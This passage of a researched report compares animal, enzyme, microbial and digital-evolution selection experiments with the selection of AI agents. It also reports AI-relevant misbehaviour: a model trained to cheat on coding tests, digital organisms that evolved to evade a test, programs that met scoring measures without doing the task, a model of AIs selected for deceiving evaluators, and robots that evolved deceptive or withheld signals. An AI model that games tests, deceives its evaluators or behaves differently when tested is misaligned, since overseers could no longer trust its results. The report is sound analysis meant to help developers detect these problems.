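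Competition for resources is a better explanation for the losses in health and fertility. An animal that puts more energy into milk or muscle has less left for fighting infection or breeding, unless it also eats more. Rauw and colleagues expect the traits that breeders leave out of their goals to lose resources first. The theory also explains why a side effect might appear late, since two traits can improve together while food is plentiful and begin to conflict when it runs short. Dairy records from before 1970 show little or no link between milk yield and poor fertility, but as yields rose, studies after 1975 reported one more often. A developer who found no conflict between two traits in an early model should test for it again in later ones.

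Side effects were clearest in meat chickens, which breeders had selected intensively and almost only for weight. Dairy and pig breeders had selected less strongly and for more traits. Dairy breeders widened their goals further after the fertility problem became apparent around 2000, shifting selection towards health and reproduction, according to an animal-breeding textbook on Groen Kennisnet. From about 2010, selection based on DNA made it easier to improve several traits together. Rauw and colleagues estimate that a change of breeding goals takes five to ten years to affect commercial animals, whereas AI developers can change their goals between training runs once they know what to measure.

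Experiments with surprising side effects are also more likely to be published than uneventful ones, so reviews of this kind probably exaggerate how common such effects are. Anderson (2007) reports one uneventful result, that a commercial strain of laying hen behaved much like unselected control strains after long selection for egg production. Scholtz and colleagues, however, think their survey underestimates side effects, because they counted only those the original reports mentioned explicitly. Even if researchers had left one uneventful growth experiment unpublished for every growth experiment they published, the true rate of harmful effects would still be nearly half.

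Some of the unexpected effects in published experiments were beneficial, such as calmer behavior in quail. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that hens selected by the performance of their whole group also survived heat better, although heat played no part in the selection.

### "You get what you screen for"

Biochemists breed enzymes by directed evolution. They mutate a gene at random, produce the resulting variants, measure each one and repeat with the best. In the Nobel lecture *Innovation by Evolution*, Arnold (2018) gives "You get what you screen for" as the method's fundamental rule.

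Arnold's group applied directed evolution to subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up proteins and loses most of its activity in the solvent dimethylformamide. They tested mutants in increasing concentrations of the solvent. In 60 per cent solvent, the final enzyme was 256 times as active as the original, and it worked as well as the original did without any solvent. Many of the useful changes were in loops around the active site, and the group couldn't explain how they helped. Developers choosing between model checkpoints likewise select without understanding what has changed.

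The rule also influenced how many variants the group tested. Microbiologists can sort millions of mutants at once by letting only the fittest microbes survive, but survival doesn't measure how well an enzyme does an industrial job. Arnold chose to measure the desired reaction directly, which limited the group to a few thousand variants per round. The equivalent choice for AI is between scoring many agents automatically and having experts carefully review a few.

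Enzymes also have weak abilities that no one has selected for. Cytochrome P450 enzymes normally transfer oxygen, but when Arnold's group gave them artificial carbon compounds, some could build three-membered carbon rings, a reaction unknown in biology. Further rounds of selection turned these weakly active enzymes into efficient catalysts. Belyaev likewise started with foxes that were already fairly friendly. An attempt to repeat his experiment with wild river otters ended because few of them would breed. Selection can quickly amplify a trait that is already present to some degree, and the same probably applies to rare habits that language models pick up from human text.

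### Which causes have counterparts in neural networks

The dustbathing result applies most directly to AI because a poor measure can cause problems even where no genes are involved. Suppose a developer selects for caution by counting how rarely agents use a dangerous tool. If the agents have never seen the tool before, the count may favour those that don't know how to use it, and these agents could become reckless once they learn.

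Pleiotropy plausibly has a counterpart in neural networks, because a network uses many of the same weights for different behaviours. As described earlier, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests also made it follow invented graders' style preferences more closely. This change came from training, not selection among agents, but it shows that the two behaviours are linked within the model. The extent of such links is uncertain, as is the extent of the link between size and calmness in poultry.

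Competition for resources partly applies to neural networks too. They have limited weights and training, and the Olmo team's mathematics-heavy data mixture weakened their model on other questions. But while an animal must keep using food to maintain its immune system, an ability stored in a network stays intact even without selection for it, as long as later training leaves the relevant weights alone. Developers can also build a larger model, which may improve both competing abilities.

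Networks have no chromosomes, so they have no strict counterpart to genetic linkage. But because population-based training copies all the weights together, it ties traits to each other even more tightly than a chromosome ties neighbouring genes. Animal breeders can separate linked traits by crossing lines over many generations. Copying alone can't separate them, though further training may, and methods that merge models are roughly equivalent to crossing.

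Drift, the change of traits by chance, is as much a problem in population-based training as in breeding. Belyaev started with 130 foxes, more than any of the PBT populations described earlier, and chance may still explain most of the differences in their coats and tails. Repeating the selection with new populations would show whether the same trait changes each time. This is expensive for large models, but developers can use a saved checkpoint as a control that never changes, whereas breeders must feed a control line of chickens for decades and it still drifts as it reproduces.

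## Breeding experiments that selected individuals or whole groups

An animal's performance in a group depends partly on its companions. A hen lays fewer eggs if her cage-mates peck her, and a quail may grow quickly by keeping others away from the feeder. AI agents can affect each other in similar ways when they share a task or a computing budget. If the selector scores each agent separately, one that takes resources from its teammates can score higher than one that helps them.

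### Direct and associative effects

Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, separated an individual's own contribution to its performance from its companions' contributions. In simplified notation:

P = D + (the sum of the companions' S) + E

- P is the individual's performance.
- D is its direct effect, meaning the effect of its inherited traits on its own performance.
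- S is an associative effect, meaning the effect of one individual's inherited traits on the performance of each companion.
- E covers everything that isn't inherited.

In a group of n members, an individual's S is added once to the score of each of its n − 1 companions but not to its own, so the individual's total effect on the group is T = D + (n − 1)S.

Suppose coding agents work in teams of four, and each finishes 8 tasks if nobody helps it. An agent that writes notes on what it has learned finishes 2 fewer tasks, but each of its teammates finishes 2 more. A note-writer has D = −2, S = +2 and T = −2 + 3 × 2 = +4. A team of four note-writers finishes 12 tasks per agent, compared with 8 in a team with no note-writers. But in any mixed team, the agents that don't write notes finish more tasks than those that do.

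Selecting the best individuals from randomly assembled groups raises D, because D is part of each individual's own score. It changes S only if S varies together with D. The change in average performance is proportional to

Var(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S)

The first term is the gain from better direct effects, and the second is the change in what each member receives from its n − 1 companions. If half the coding agents write notes, Var(D) is 1 and Cov(D, S) is −1, so the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. The average score therefore falls even though the selector keeps choosing high scorers.

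Ellen and colleagues applied these formulas to estimates from laying hens that injure and kill each other by pecking. For crossbred hens caged with unrelated companions, they predicted that selecting the longest-lived individuals would shorten average survival by 8.1 days per generation, while selecting the best groups would lengthen it by 10.5 days. In purebred hens, direct and associative effects were positively correlated, and selecting individuals would lengthen survival by 9.7 days. They also found no consistent pattern across species. In mink, for example, animals that bite more also receive more bites. A developer would therefore need to measure both effects to know whether agents with high scores harm their teammates.

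### Selection within and between groups

The Price equation can separate competition within groups from competition between them. If all groups are the same size and copies have the same traits as their parents, it becomes

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

- z is an individual's trait value and w its fitness, as before.
- Z and W are the averages of z and w within a group.
- Cov(W, Z) compares groups. It is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more copies.
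- E[Cov(w, z)] is the average of the covariances inside the groups. It is negative if members with more of the trait leave fewer copies than their companions.

The table gives the scores of two teams from the note-writing example.

| Team | Note-writers | Other agents | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 agents, 10 tasks each | 1 agent, 14 tasks | 11 |
| B | 1 agent, 6 tasks | 3 agents, 10 tasks each | 9 |

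Suppose each agent leaves copies in proportion to the tasks it finishes. Team A has more note-writers and a higher average output, so the difference between teams raises the note-writers' share by 2.5 percentage points. Within each team, note-writers finish fewer tasks than the others, which lowers their share by 7.5 points. Their share therefore falls from 50 to 45 per cent, and average output falls from 10 tasks to 9.8.

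If the selector instead copies whole teams in proportion to their averages, all members of a team are copied equally often and the second term is zero. The share of note-writers then rises to 52.5 per cent. If the selector keeps only team A, the share rises to 75 per cent in one step.

Choosing teams works here because the teams differ. If each team had two note-writers, their averages would be equal and the selector would have no basis for choosing between them. Breeders can make groups differ more by grouping relatives, who tend to share helpful or harmful traits.

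Breeders can also combine individual and group selection. In *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups*, Griffing (1969) derived an index that weights an individual's effects on its own trait (direct values) and on the traits of others in its group (associate values) so that the population average never falls, whether group members cooperate or compete.

### Muir's hens

In 1982 the American geneticist William Muir began breeding White Leghorn hens to live together in cages. Each cage held hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected the family as a whole (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Hens from an unselected control line lived one to a cage.

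Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1 per cent among control hens, which lived alone and so could not be pecked. Most of the improvement came by the third generation. A 1998 review gives the starting mortality as 30.6 per cent, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but even from that figure mortality fell by more than two thirds.

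Over the same generations, the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. The average hen survived 348 days, up from 169, and laid 0.68 eggs a day, up from 0.52. Longer survival therefore accounts for most of the increase. Egg weight did not change.

Because the controls lived alone, these figures can't rule out that conditions in the group cages improved over the years. A later comparison avoided this problem by housing three strains in the same kinds of cage after seven generations of selection. In 12-hen cages, mortality at 58 weeks was 89 per cent in a commercial strain, 54 per cent in the control line and 20 per cent in the selected line. The selected line descended from the controls, so the difference between 54 and 20 per cent is good evidence that selection changed the hens. The commercial strain was a separate stock, so its higher mortality could have other causes.

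Ellen and colleagues describe a less dramatic attempt at a commercial breeding company. The company kept breeding candidates in single cages and chose them by how long their relatives survived in family groups. Hens from the high-survival line outlived those from a low-survival line by 26 to 29 days. Compared with unselected controls, the high-survival hens lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 fewer days in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. Selection was weak because the company had to mate the candidates before it knew much about their relatives' survival. The hens also lived at different locations over the years, and deaths from pecking depend heavily on crowding, light and climate.

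### Dependence on the testing environment

The commercial strain had the most deaths in 12-hen cages but laid best in single cages. A breeder who tested hens alone would have picked the strain that did worst in a group.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on behaviour, also found that differences between the strains depended on housing. Among young adult hens in single cages, the three strains behaved alike. In 12-hen cages, they differed in 6 of 12 kinds of behaviour. The selected hens fought and threatened each other least, the controls more, and the commercial strain most.

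However, selection had not made the birds peaceful in general. When the researchers matched birds in pairs, selected hens were no less aggressive than control hens, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and dominated them. Muir had selected for survival and egg production in cages of related hens, which is a different situation from a contest between two birds. Similarly, agents selected for working well in teams may not be considerate when they negotiate one to one.

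An earlier group-selection trial had failed under mild conditions, which can make associative effects too small to select on because companions have little reason or opportunity to harm each other. Something similar may have happened in a pig experiment that Ellen and colleagues review, in which breeders selected one line for good effects on companions' growth and another for bad effects. The offspring grew equally fast, perhaps because the researchers had limited harmful behaviour to protect the animals. The line selected for good effects still showed less ear biting and tail damage.

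Piles, David and colleagues (2017), in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, studied more than 6,000 rabbits, giving some unlimited food and others 75 per cent of that amount. With unlimited food, a rabbit's genetic effects on its own growth and on its cage-mates' growth were roughly uncorrelated. With limited food, the correlation was about −0.5, so rabbits with genes for fast growth tended to slow their cage-mates' growth. Rabbits' total genetic merit under the two regimes had a correlation of only 0.26, although this estimate was imprecise. The team concluded that breeding for growth with unlimited food might completely fail to improve growth when food is limited. Similarly, giving each AI agent a large computing budget of its own during testing could hide a tendency to use up a shared one.

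Group size also matters. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, showed that if breeders select in groups of one size and keep the animals in groups of another, performance can fall under either individual or group selection. In the coding example, a note-writer in a team of two completes 2 fewer tasks and helps its teammate complete 2 more, so the team's output doesn't change. Selecting the best pairs would therefore not favour note-writing, even though it adds 4 tasks to the output of a team of four.

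### Quail and beetles

In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) tested whether housing relatives together is enough to change the result of selection. They bred quail for weight at 43 days and kept them in cages of 16. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two did. In both lines, the researchers ranked the birds by genetic merit, which they estimated from each bird's own weight and its relatives' weights using the same statistical method. Birds that died before being weighed, usually from fighting or pecking, counted as zero grams.

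A new cycle of selection began every three weeks, and five cycles made up a generation. Over 18 cycles, birds in the kin groups gained 1.30 grams per cycle, while those in random groups gained 0.13 grams, which was too little to distinguish from zero. In the later cycles, mortality was 6.6 per cent in kin groups and 8.5 per cent in random groups.

Kin groups work better because a quail with an inherited tendency to harm its cage-mates probably lives with birds that share the tendency, so its own weight suffers. The ranking method also used relatives' weights, and in kin groups those relatives were the bird's cage-mates. In effect, each cage-mate's weight counted 23 per cent as much as the bird's own.

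Griffing's formula explains why the random groups made so little progress. The variance of the direct effects was 24.6, and their covariance with the associative effects was −1.2. With 15 companions, the sum is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, so harm to companions cancelled nearly three quarters of the direct gain. The correlation between the two effects was only −0.24, but the small harm to each companion added up over the cage. If the correlation had been below about −0.32, selecting the heaviest quail would have made the population lighter.

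The variance of the birds' total effects (T) was about 223, compared with about 165 for their weights. This is possible because most of each bird's total effect is on other birds' weights. Selecting groups can therefore change performance faster than the ordinary breeder's equation allows. In Muir's hens, the first response to group selection was larger than the chosen parents' own advantage.

In a companion experiment, the breeders didn't house relatives together. They selected each quail on the sum of its estimated direct and associative effects. The gain was 0.52 grams per cycle, more than in the random groups but less than in the kin groups. Housing relatives together avoids the need to estimate associative effects, which is hard to do accurately.

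Developers can go further than breeders by putting an agent in a team with exact copies of itself, as experimenters have done with robot colonies. Each member's expected score then equals T, so choosing the agent with the best score also chooses the best team. This test doesn't show how the agent treats agents unlike itself, so a developer would also have to test it in mixed teams if it will work in them.

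Group selection can work without putting relatives together. The biologist Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for large or small populations, and Ellen and colleagues note that he had assembled the groups at random. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the groups averaged 178 beetles in the large line and 20 in the small one. When Wade selected individuals for larger populations instead, the next generation's populations were smaller.

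Selecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from, which increases inbreeding. Muir and colleagues calculated that for their quail, giving moderate weight to the group's performance would achieve nearly the full benefit in kin groups while keeping more families.

### Microbial communities

Microbiologists select whole communities because some jobs, such as breaking down a pollutant, may need several species. They grow many small communities in separate tubes, measure how well each does the job, and use the best ones to start the next set of tubes. But the cells reproduce several times between rounds of selection. If doing the job takes resources away from growth, cells that contribute nothing multiply faster and make up a growing share of every tube.

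Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, modelled selection among communities of two species. The Helper digests waste and releases a by-product that the Manufacturer needs. The Manufacturer gives up part of its growth to make a useful product, and a community's score is the total amount of that product. They simulated 100 communities, each of which doubled about six times per round.

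When the simulated experimenter chose communities at random, cells that made no product took over and production fell to zero. Choosing the best one or two communities prevented this but hardly raised production, because most of the winners had started with a chance advantage. An experimenter who tries to transfer 100 cells with a pipette may transfer anywhere from 70 to 130, and a community that starts with more cells makes more product. It doesn't pass this advantage on, so the score had low heritability, in the terms of the breeder's equation.

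Production rose almost to its maximum when each new community received fixed amounts of both species, as if from a cell-sorting machine. With ordinary pipetting, choosing the top ten communities worked better than choosing only the best one or two, because good communities with unlucky starts could then reproduce. Once the starts were equal, concentrating on the very best worked better. In one version, the Helper could evolve to outgrow the Manufacturer. It nearly eliminated the Manufacturer when selection was ineffective, but effective selection kept the Helper's growth slow enough for both to survive.

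Xie and Shou (2021), in *Steering ecological-evolutionary dynamics to improve artificial selection of microbial communities*, found that heritability also depends on the mix of species. The communities tended to return to the same mix each round, and at some mixes most differences in production came from chance. Changing the mix, for example by adding extra Helper cells to each new community, could make the cells' inherited traits matter more, and production then improved faster.

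Experiments have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments that compared selection with random choice. The selected communities did about 28 per cent better on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7 per cent worse to 76 per cent better. One experiment had a result nine times that of its control, and without it the average gain was about 9 per cent. Selection worked better when researchers kept the communities separate and when they chose among more of them. Both conditions increase the differences between groups, on which the between-group term of the Price equation depends. Thirteen experiments are too few for firm conclusions.

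More recently, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues selected bacterial communities for their ability to break down metalworking fluid, an industrial pollutant (*Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, 2024). They started with 29 communities of four species each, drawn from a pool of 11. Every week they took apart the ten best communities and used their species to build 29 new ones, either repeating a successful combination or swapping one species. They also penalised communities in which a species died out. After 18 rounds, the five best communities degraded 73 per cent of the pollutant, compared with 62 per cent at the start and 63 per cent in a line where communities were chosen at random.

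The best community included a free-rider, *Aeromonas caviae*, which degraded little of the pollutant by itself and made some of its partners worse at degrading it. In another successful community, removing this species raised degradation from 30 to 47 per cent in a follow-up test. Selection was based only on the scores of whole communities, so a harmful species could survive if the other members performed well enough. A pair of species did at least as well as the winning community of four.

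Ten of the 11 species changed little over the 18 rounds. The exception, *Comamonas testosteroni*, grew much better than its ancestor but degraded slightly less of the pollutant, 52 per cent instead of 56. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from finding better combinations of existing species. *C. testosteroni* may have evolved to put more resources into growth and fewer into degrading the pollutant, but the researchers did not test this.

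Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities*, simulated a similar "disassembly" method with 15 species over 50 rounds. In 17 of 50 runs, the method found the best of the 32,767 possible combinations of species. Within species, cells evolved to invest less in breaking down toxins, and selecting communities did not prevent this. But the cells also grew faster, and their larger numbers made up for the lower investment.

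The gains depended on the experimenter rebuilding every community with equal numbers of each species. When the best communities grew for 25 rounds without this control, their scores dropped by 0.21 on average, almost all of the 0.22 that selection had added. Communities from the simpler methods, where the species proportions had been left to settle on their own, lost only 0.02 or 0.03. A team of AI agents selected with a fixed number of each type could have the same weakness if users later change its make-up.

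### Comparison with learning inside PBT agents

PBT also has a fast process between rounds of selection, because each agent keeps learning. An agent resembles a tube of microbes in this respect, but the resemblance alone is not a reason to expect useless parts of the network to spread inside it as free-riding cells do.

In a microbial community, making the product slows a cell's growth, so free-riding cells that don't make it multiply faster than their neighbours, whatever the effect on the community. A neural network has no built-in equivalent of this conflict, because its parts don't reproduce. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together towards one objective, so a part gains no advantage by contributing nothing. If the training objective and the selection score reward the same behaviour, learning between rounds helps selection.

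A similar conflict can arise if the two loops reward different things. If the outer loop copied teams of coding agents by their joint score while the inner loop rewarded each agent only for its own tasks, agents in every team would learn to stop writing notes. In the earlier example, copying teams in proportion to their averages raised the share of note-writers by 2.5 percentage points. If training lowered the share by more than that between rounds, note-writing would die out. Longer training between rounds would make this worse, just as longer growth periods help free-riding cells.

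One remedy open to developers but not to microbiologists is to change what the inner loop rewards, for instance by rewarding learning agents for the group's result. Developers can also freeze an agent's weights so that it stops learning. This is roughly equivalent to Arias-Sánchez and colleagues' suggestion to start every round from frozen stocks of the original bacteria.

The findings about luck and free-riders don't depend on this analogy. PBT scores are also noisy, and copying from the top 20 per cent of agents gives good but unlucky agents a chance of being copied, just as choosing the top ten did for communities in the simulation. A high joint score also doesn't show that every team member contributed. Removing one species at a time exposed the free-rider in the pollutant experiment, and a developer can check a team of agents the same way, by repeating the test without each member in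 turn.

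## Programs and robots evolved by selection

In digital evolution, a computer copies a set of instructions or network weights, changes the copies at random, and keeps those that score well or copy themselves fastest. It can run a thousand generations of small programs in a short time, while breeding as many generations of hens would take many centuries. Researchers can also restart a population from the same ancestor under different conditions and inspect every organism that results. Most of the experiments below have an outer loop but no inner loop, because the organisms don't learn during their lives. Any disposition that appears in these experiments comes from selection and random change, not from training.

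### A speed test that organisms evolved to pass

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects researchers' stories of unexpected results. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with self-replicating programs that compete for processor time. A program that performs certain tasks on its inputs runs faster and so copies itself sooner.

Ofria wanted to study how these organisms become robust to mutation, without the added effect of ever faster replication. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and kept the others. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise.

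The test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The test therefore recorded no replication, and the system did not remove them. In the main environment, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their parents.

Ofria then gave the test random inputs from the same distribution as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. The system tested only new mutants, so once an organism passed, its exact copies were not tested. If those copies multiplied 10 per cent faster per generation than the rest of the population, they would make up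 for the halved chance of passing in about seven generations.

The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, while the system ran, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Removal no longer depended on a single trial in a separate environment.

This result arose because the main environment rewarded fast replication, while the test removed organisms that replicated fast in it. An AI developer creates similar pressures by rewarding a behaviour in training, perhaps by accident, and then rejecting models that show it in a test. Unlike the language models that remark on being tested, the organisms had no concept of a test, so this kind of evasion doesn't require one. But Ofria's system tested every new mutant over many generations. A developer usually rejects only a handful of models, so evasion that has to evolve from nothing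 would have far fewer chances to appear.

### Meeting a measure without doing the task

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving modified versions of it and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

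In another program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. The program that deleted the files therefore had no advantage over the others, but the score also no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

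Peter Krcah had a similar problem when breeding simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Scores improved nearly tenfold in some runs. The winners were long poles with a heavy block on top. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah discovered the problem only by watching the creatures, because the scores alone looked like a great success.

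*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. If an AI's share depends on its real capability plus a bonus for deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both capability and deception. This result assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria instead of human judgement. This would remove the bonus for fooling a person, but programs can also exploit objective criteria, as when an empty list passed GenProg's sorting test.

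### How much the anecdotes can support

The collection's organisers used digital evolution mailing lists to ask for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and printed 32 stories as "greatest hits". The contributors gave first-hand accounts, and other publications also describe several of the experiments.

One reliable case is enough to show that selection can produce organisms that behave differently in a test, but such cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. The organisers asked for surprises and chose the best ones. Researchers also often fix a faulty measure without reporting it, which creates a bias in the other direction.

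Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably that experimenters select for something other than what they intended. This claim compares kinds of surprise and doesn't indicate what share of experiments produce one. A developer can still use the stories as a list of weaknesses to check for, such as test inputs that never change or answer files that an agent can delete.

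### Robots that signalled with light

To learn how often a disposition evolves, researchers have to repeat the same experiment many times. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) did this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They evolved robot controllers in a realistic simulation, then loaded them into real robots, which behaved the same way.

The robots searched a three-metre-square arena that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Using the light did not directly lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of a colony's ten robots fitted around it and they sometimes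 pushed each other away.

A small neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and the robot's genome set the strength of each connection. The first generation had random genomes. Each experiment had 100 colonies of 10 robots and ran for 500 generations. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated. The team selected either the best 20 per cent of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20 per cent of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and ran control experiments with the blue lights disabled.

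| Colony members | Selection | Foraging with lights disabled | Signals that evolved | Effect of signalling on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Best | Helpful | Better |
| Identical | Individuals | Intermediate | Helpful | Better |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Worst | Helpful | Better |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Intermediate | Deceptive | Worse |

Helpful signals took two forms. Among identical robots selected by colony, 12 of the 20 runs produced robots that lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other 8, robots lit up near poison, and in 7 of those they avoided blue light. Robots that signalled at food scored about 260 on average, compared with 197 for those that signalled at poison. Yet no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken the communication.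 Selection can therefore preserve a less effective signalling system because every small step away from it lowers the score.

When robots were unrelated and selected individually, they tended to light up far from the food. This drew competitors away and left more room at the food for others, including the signaller when it got there. In Griffing's terms, the light had a harmful associative effect. These colonies did worse than colonies that couldn't signal, even though the selector had picked the highest individual scorers in every generation.

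The team placed each robot 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its light on and recorded whether it moved closer. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to the blue light on average, although one would expect robots in such a population to evolve to avoid or ignore it.

Floreano and colleagues propose that the robots' deception depended on an attraction to blue light that had evolved earlier. In early generations, robots switched their lights on and off at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere. Approaching blue light was then a good way to find food. Once most robots did so, a robot could gain by lighting up away from the food. Two further results support this account. Robots forced to signal at random also became attracted to blue light, and in the main experiment the attraction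 weakened significantly over the last 200 generations.

### The cost of selecting whole colonies

Selecting by colony prevented deceptive signals even among unrelated robots. But with the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony were the worst foragers. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences between the control groups to how efficiently selection worked in each.

Colony selection would be inefficient here because many poor foragers would reproduce thanks to good companions. In a rough calculation that assumes the robots in a colony don't affect each other's scores, the averages of ten unrelated robots vary only about a third as much as individual scores (1/√10, or 0.32). Choosing the top fifth of individuals therefore picks robots that average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, while choosing the top fifth of colonies picks robots that average only 0.44 above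 it.

Colonies of identical robots avoid this problem because their average scores differ as much as the robots' inherited abilities do, and averaging ten scores reduces the effect of luck. A developer who copies whole teams of different agents may therefore discourage deception but make slower progress on ordinary skills.

### Hiding information and the effect of relatedness

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), a follow-up on unrelated robots selected individually, measured how well the blue light indicated the direction of the food. The index runs from 0 (no indication) to 1 (perfect prediction).

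When robots could evolve their use of the light, the index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16 because robots that had found food stayed near it with their lights sometimes on. The index then fell sharply as the robots used their lights less, particularly near food. It never reached zero, though, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end.

According to the team, hiding food benefits a robot only while other robots respond to the light. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food harmed the signaller less. Selection against lighting up near food then weakened until random mutation balanced it. The final populations were very mixed. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. A developer who tested a few agents from such a population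 could easily misjudge the rest.

Cutting the mutation rate by 99% halfway through the experiment reduced signalling near food by a third. The light remained just as informative, however, because the robots also became better at finding food and more of them gathered there. An agent can reveal information through its ordinary behaviour even when it signals less.

These results make "deceptive" a less exact description, since much of what the robots did was closer to withholding information. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) add a more elaborate example, from a personal communication, in the preprint of their collection. Some robots still lit up after finding food, but drove behind the food source, where others could not see the light.

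A later study by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, compared five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each level, and always selected individuals. The robots foraged in groups of eight, with room for six at the food. The more closely related they were, the more reliably the light indicated the food and the better they foraged. Relatedness made no significant difference to foraging among robots that couldn't see blue light, so the benefit came from communication. At zero relatedness, robots that could see the light did worse than robots that couldn't.

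Groups of seven identical robots and one outsider performed about as well as groups of eight identical robots, so a group could perform well without complete relatedness. This is encouraging for developers who want some variety in a team, but the outsider in these experiments was usually no better adapted to exploiting the others than they were to exploiting it. Selection would favour robots that specialise in deceiving large groups only if they met such groups often.

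How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how honest their signals were. Populations that signalled more foraged worse when the robots were unrelated and better when they were identical, with no significant relation at the three intermediate levels of relatedness. The researchers instead judged reliability by whether what the receiving robot saw pointed to food. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to check whether teammates who rely on an agent's messages end up with correct information.

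Individual scoring, unrelated companions and competition for something scarce favoured deception in these experiments, even though the networks were too small to plan it. The experiments can't show how strongly the same conditions would affect a language model, because the networks started with random connections, while a language model starts with habits of communication learned from human text.

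### When slower programs beat faster ones

Robustness can evolve without a test for it if copying often introduces errors. An organism's success then depends on both how fast it replicates and what share of its offspring are viable. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) expresses this as growth rate = σ × Q, where σ is replication speed and Q is the viable share.

The simplest example has two kinds of program, and every mutation is either harmless or fatal. One program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as the other, but only one in ten of its mutations is harmless, compared with one in five for the slower program. The table gives their growth rates, with the slower program's copying speed set at 1.

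| Offspring with a mutation | Fast, fragile program | Slow, tolerant program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 91% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.20 |

When 50 per cent of offspring carry a mutation, for instance, 50 per cent of the fast program's offspring are unmutated and another 5 per cent have a harmless mutation, so its relative rate of producing working offspring is 1.5 × 0.55, or about 0.83. The fast program wins until about 91 per cent of offspring carry a mutation. Above that, the slow program wins because it tolerates mutations better. If the fast program were only 10 per cent faster, it would lose its lead at about 53 per cent.

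Wilke, Adami, Ofria and others tested this idea with digital organisms in 2001. According to Caltech, they evolved 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, with one member of each pair mutating four times as often as the other. After 1,000 generations, they took the 12 pairs with the largest differences in copying speed. The organisms from the low-mutation populations copied themselves at least 50 per cent faster than their partners, and in two pairs more than ten times faster. They then made the partners compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster organism won at low rates and the slower one won at high rates.

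The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". On a map where height represents fitness, the fast organisms sit on a tall, narrow peak, and most mutations take their offspring down its steep sides. The slow ones sit on a lower, broader peak, where mutated offspring stay near the top.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005) and found the same effect under the original conditions. When they randomised the priorities that decide which organisms run first, the average mutation rate at which the slower organism took over rose from 1.39 to 2.05 per genome, and one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern. The effect seems real, but the mutation rate needed for it depends on details of the experiment. In 2003, Wilke and Adami found no clear evidence for it in viruses, but Harris cites a 2007 virus study,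 *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, as confirming the prediction.

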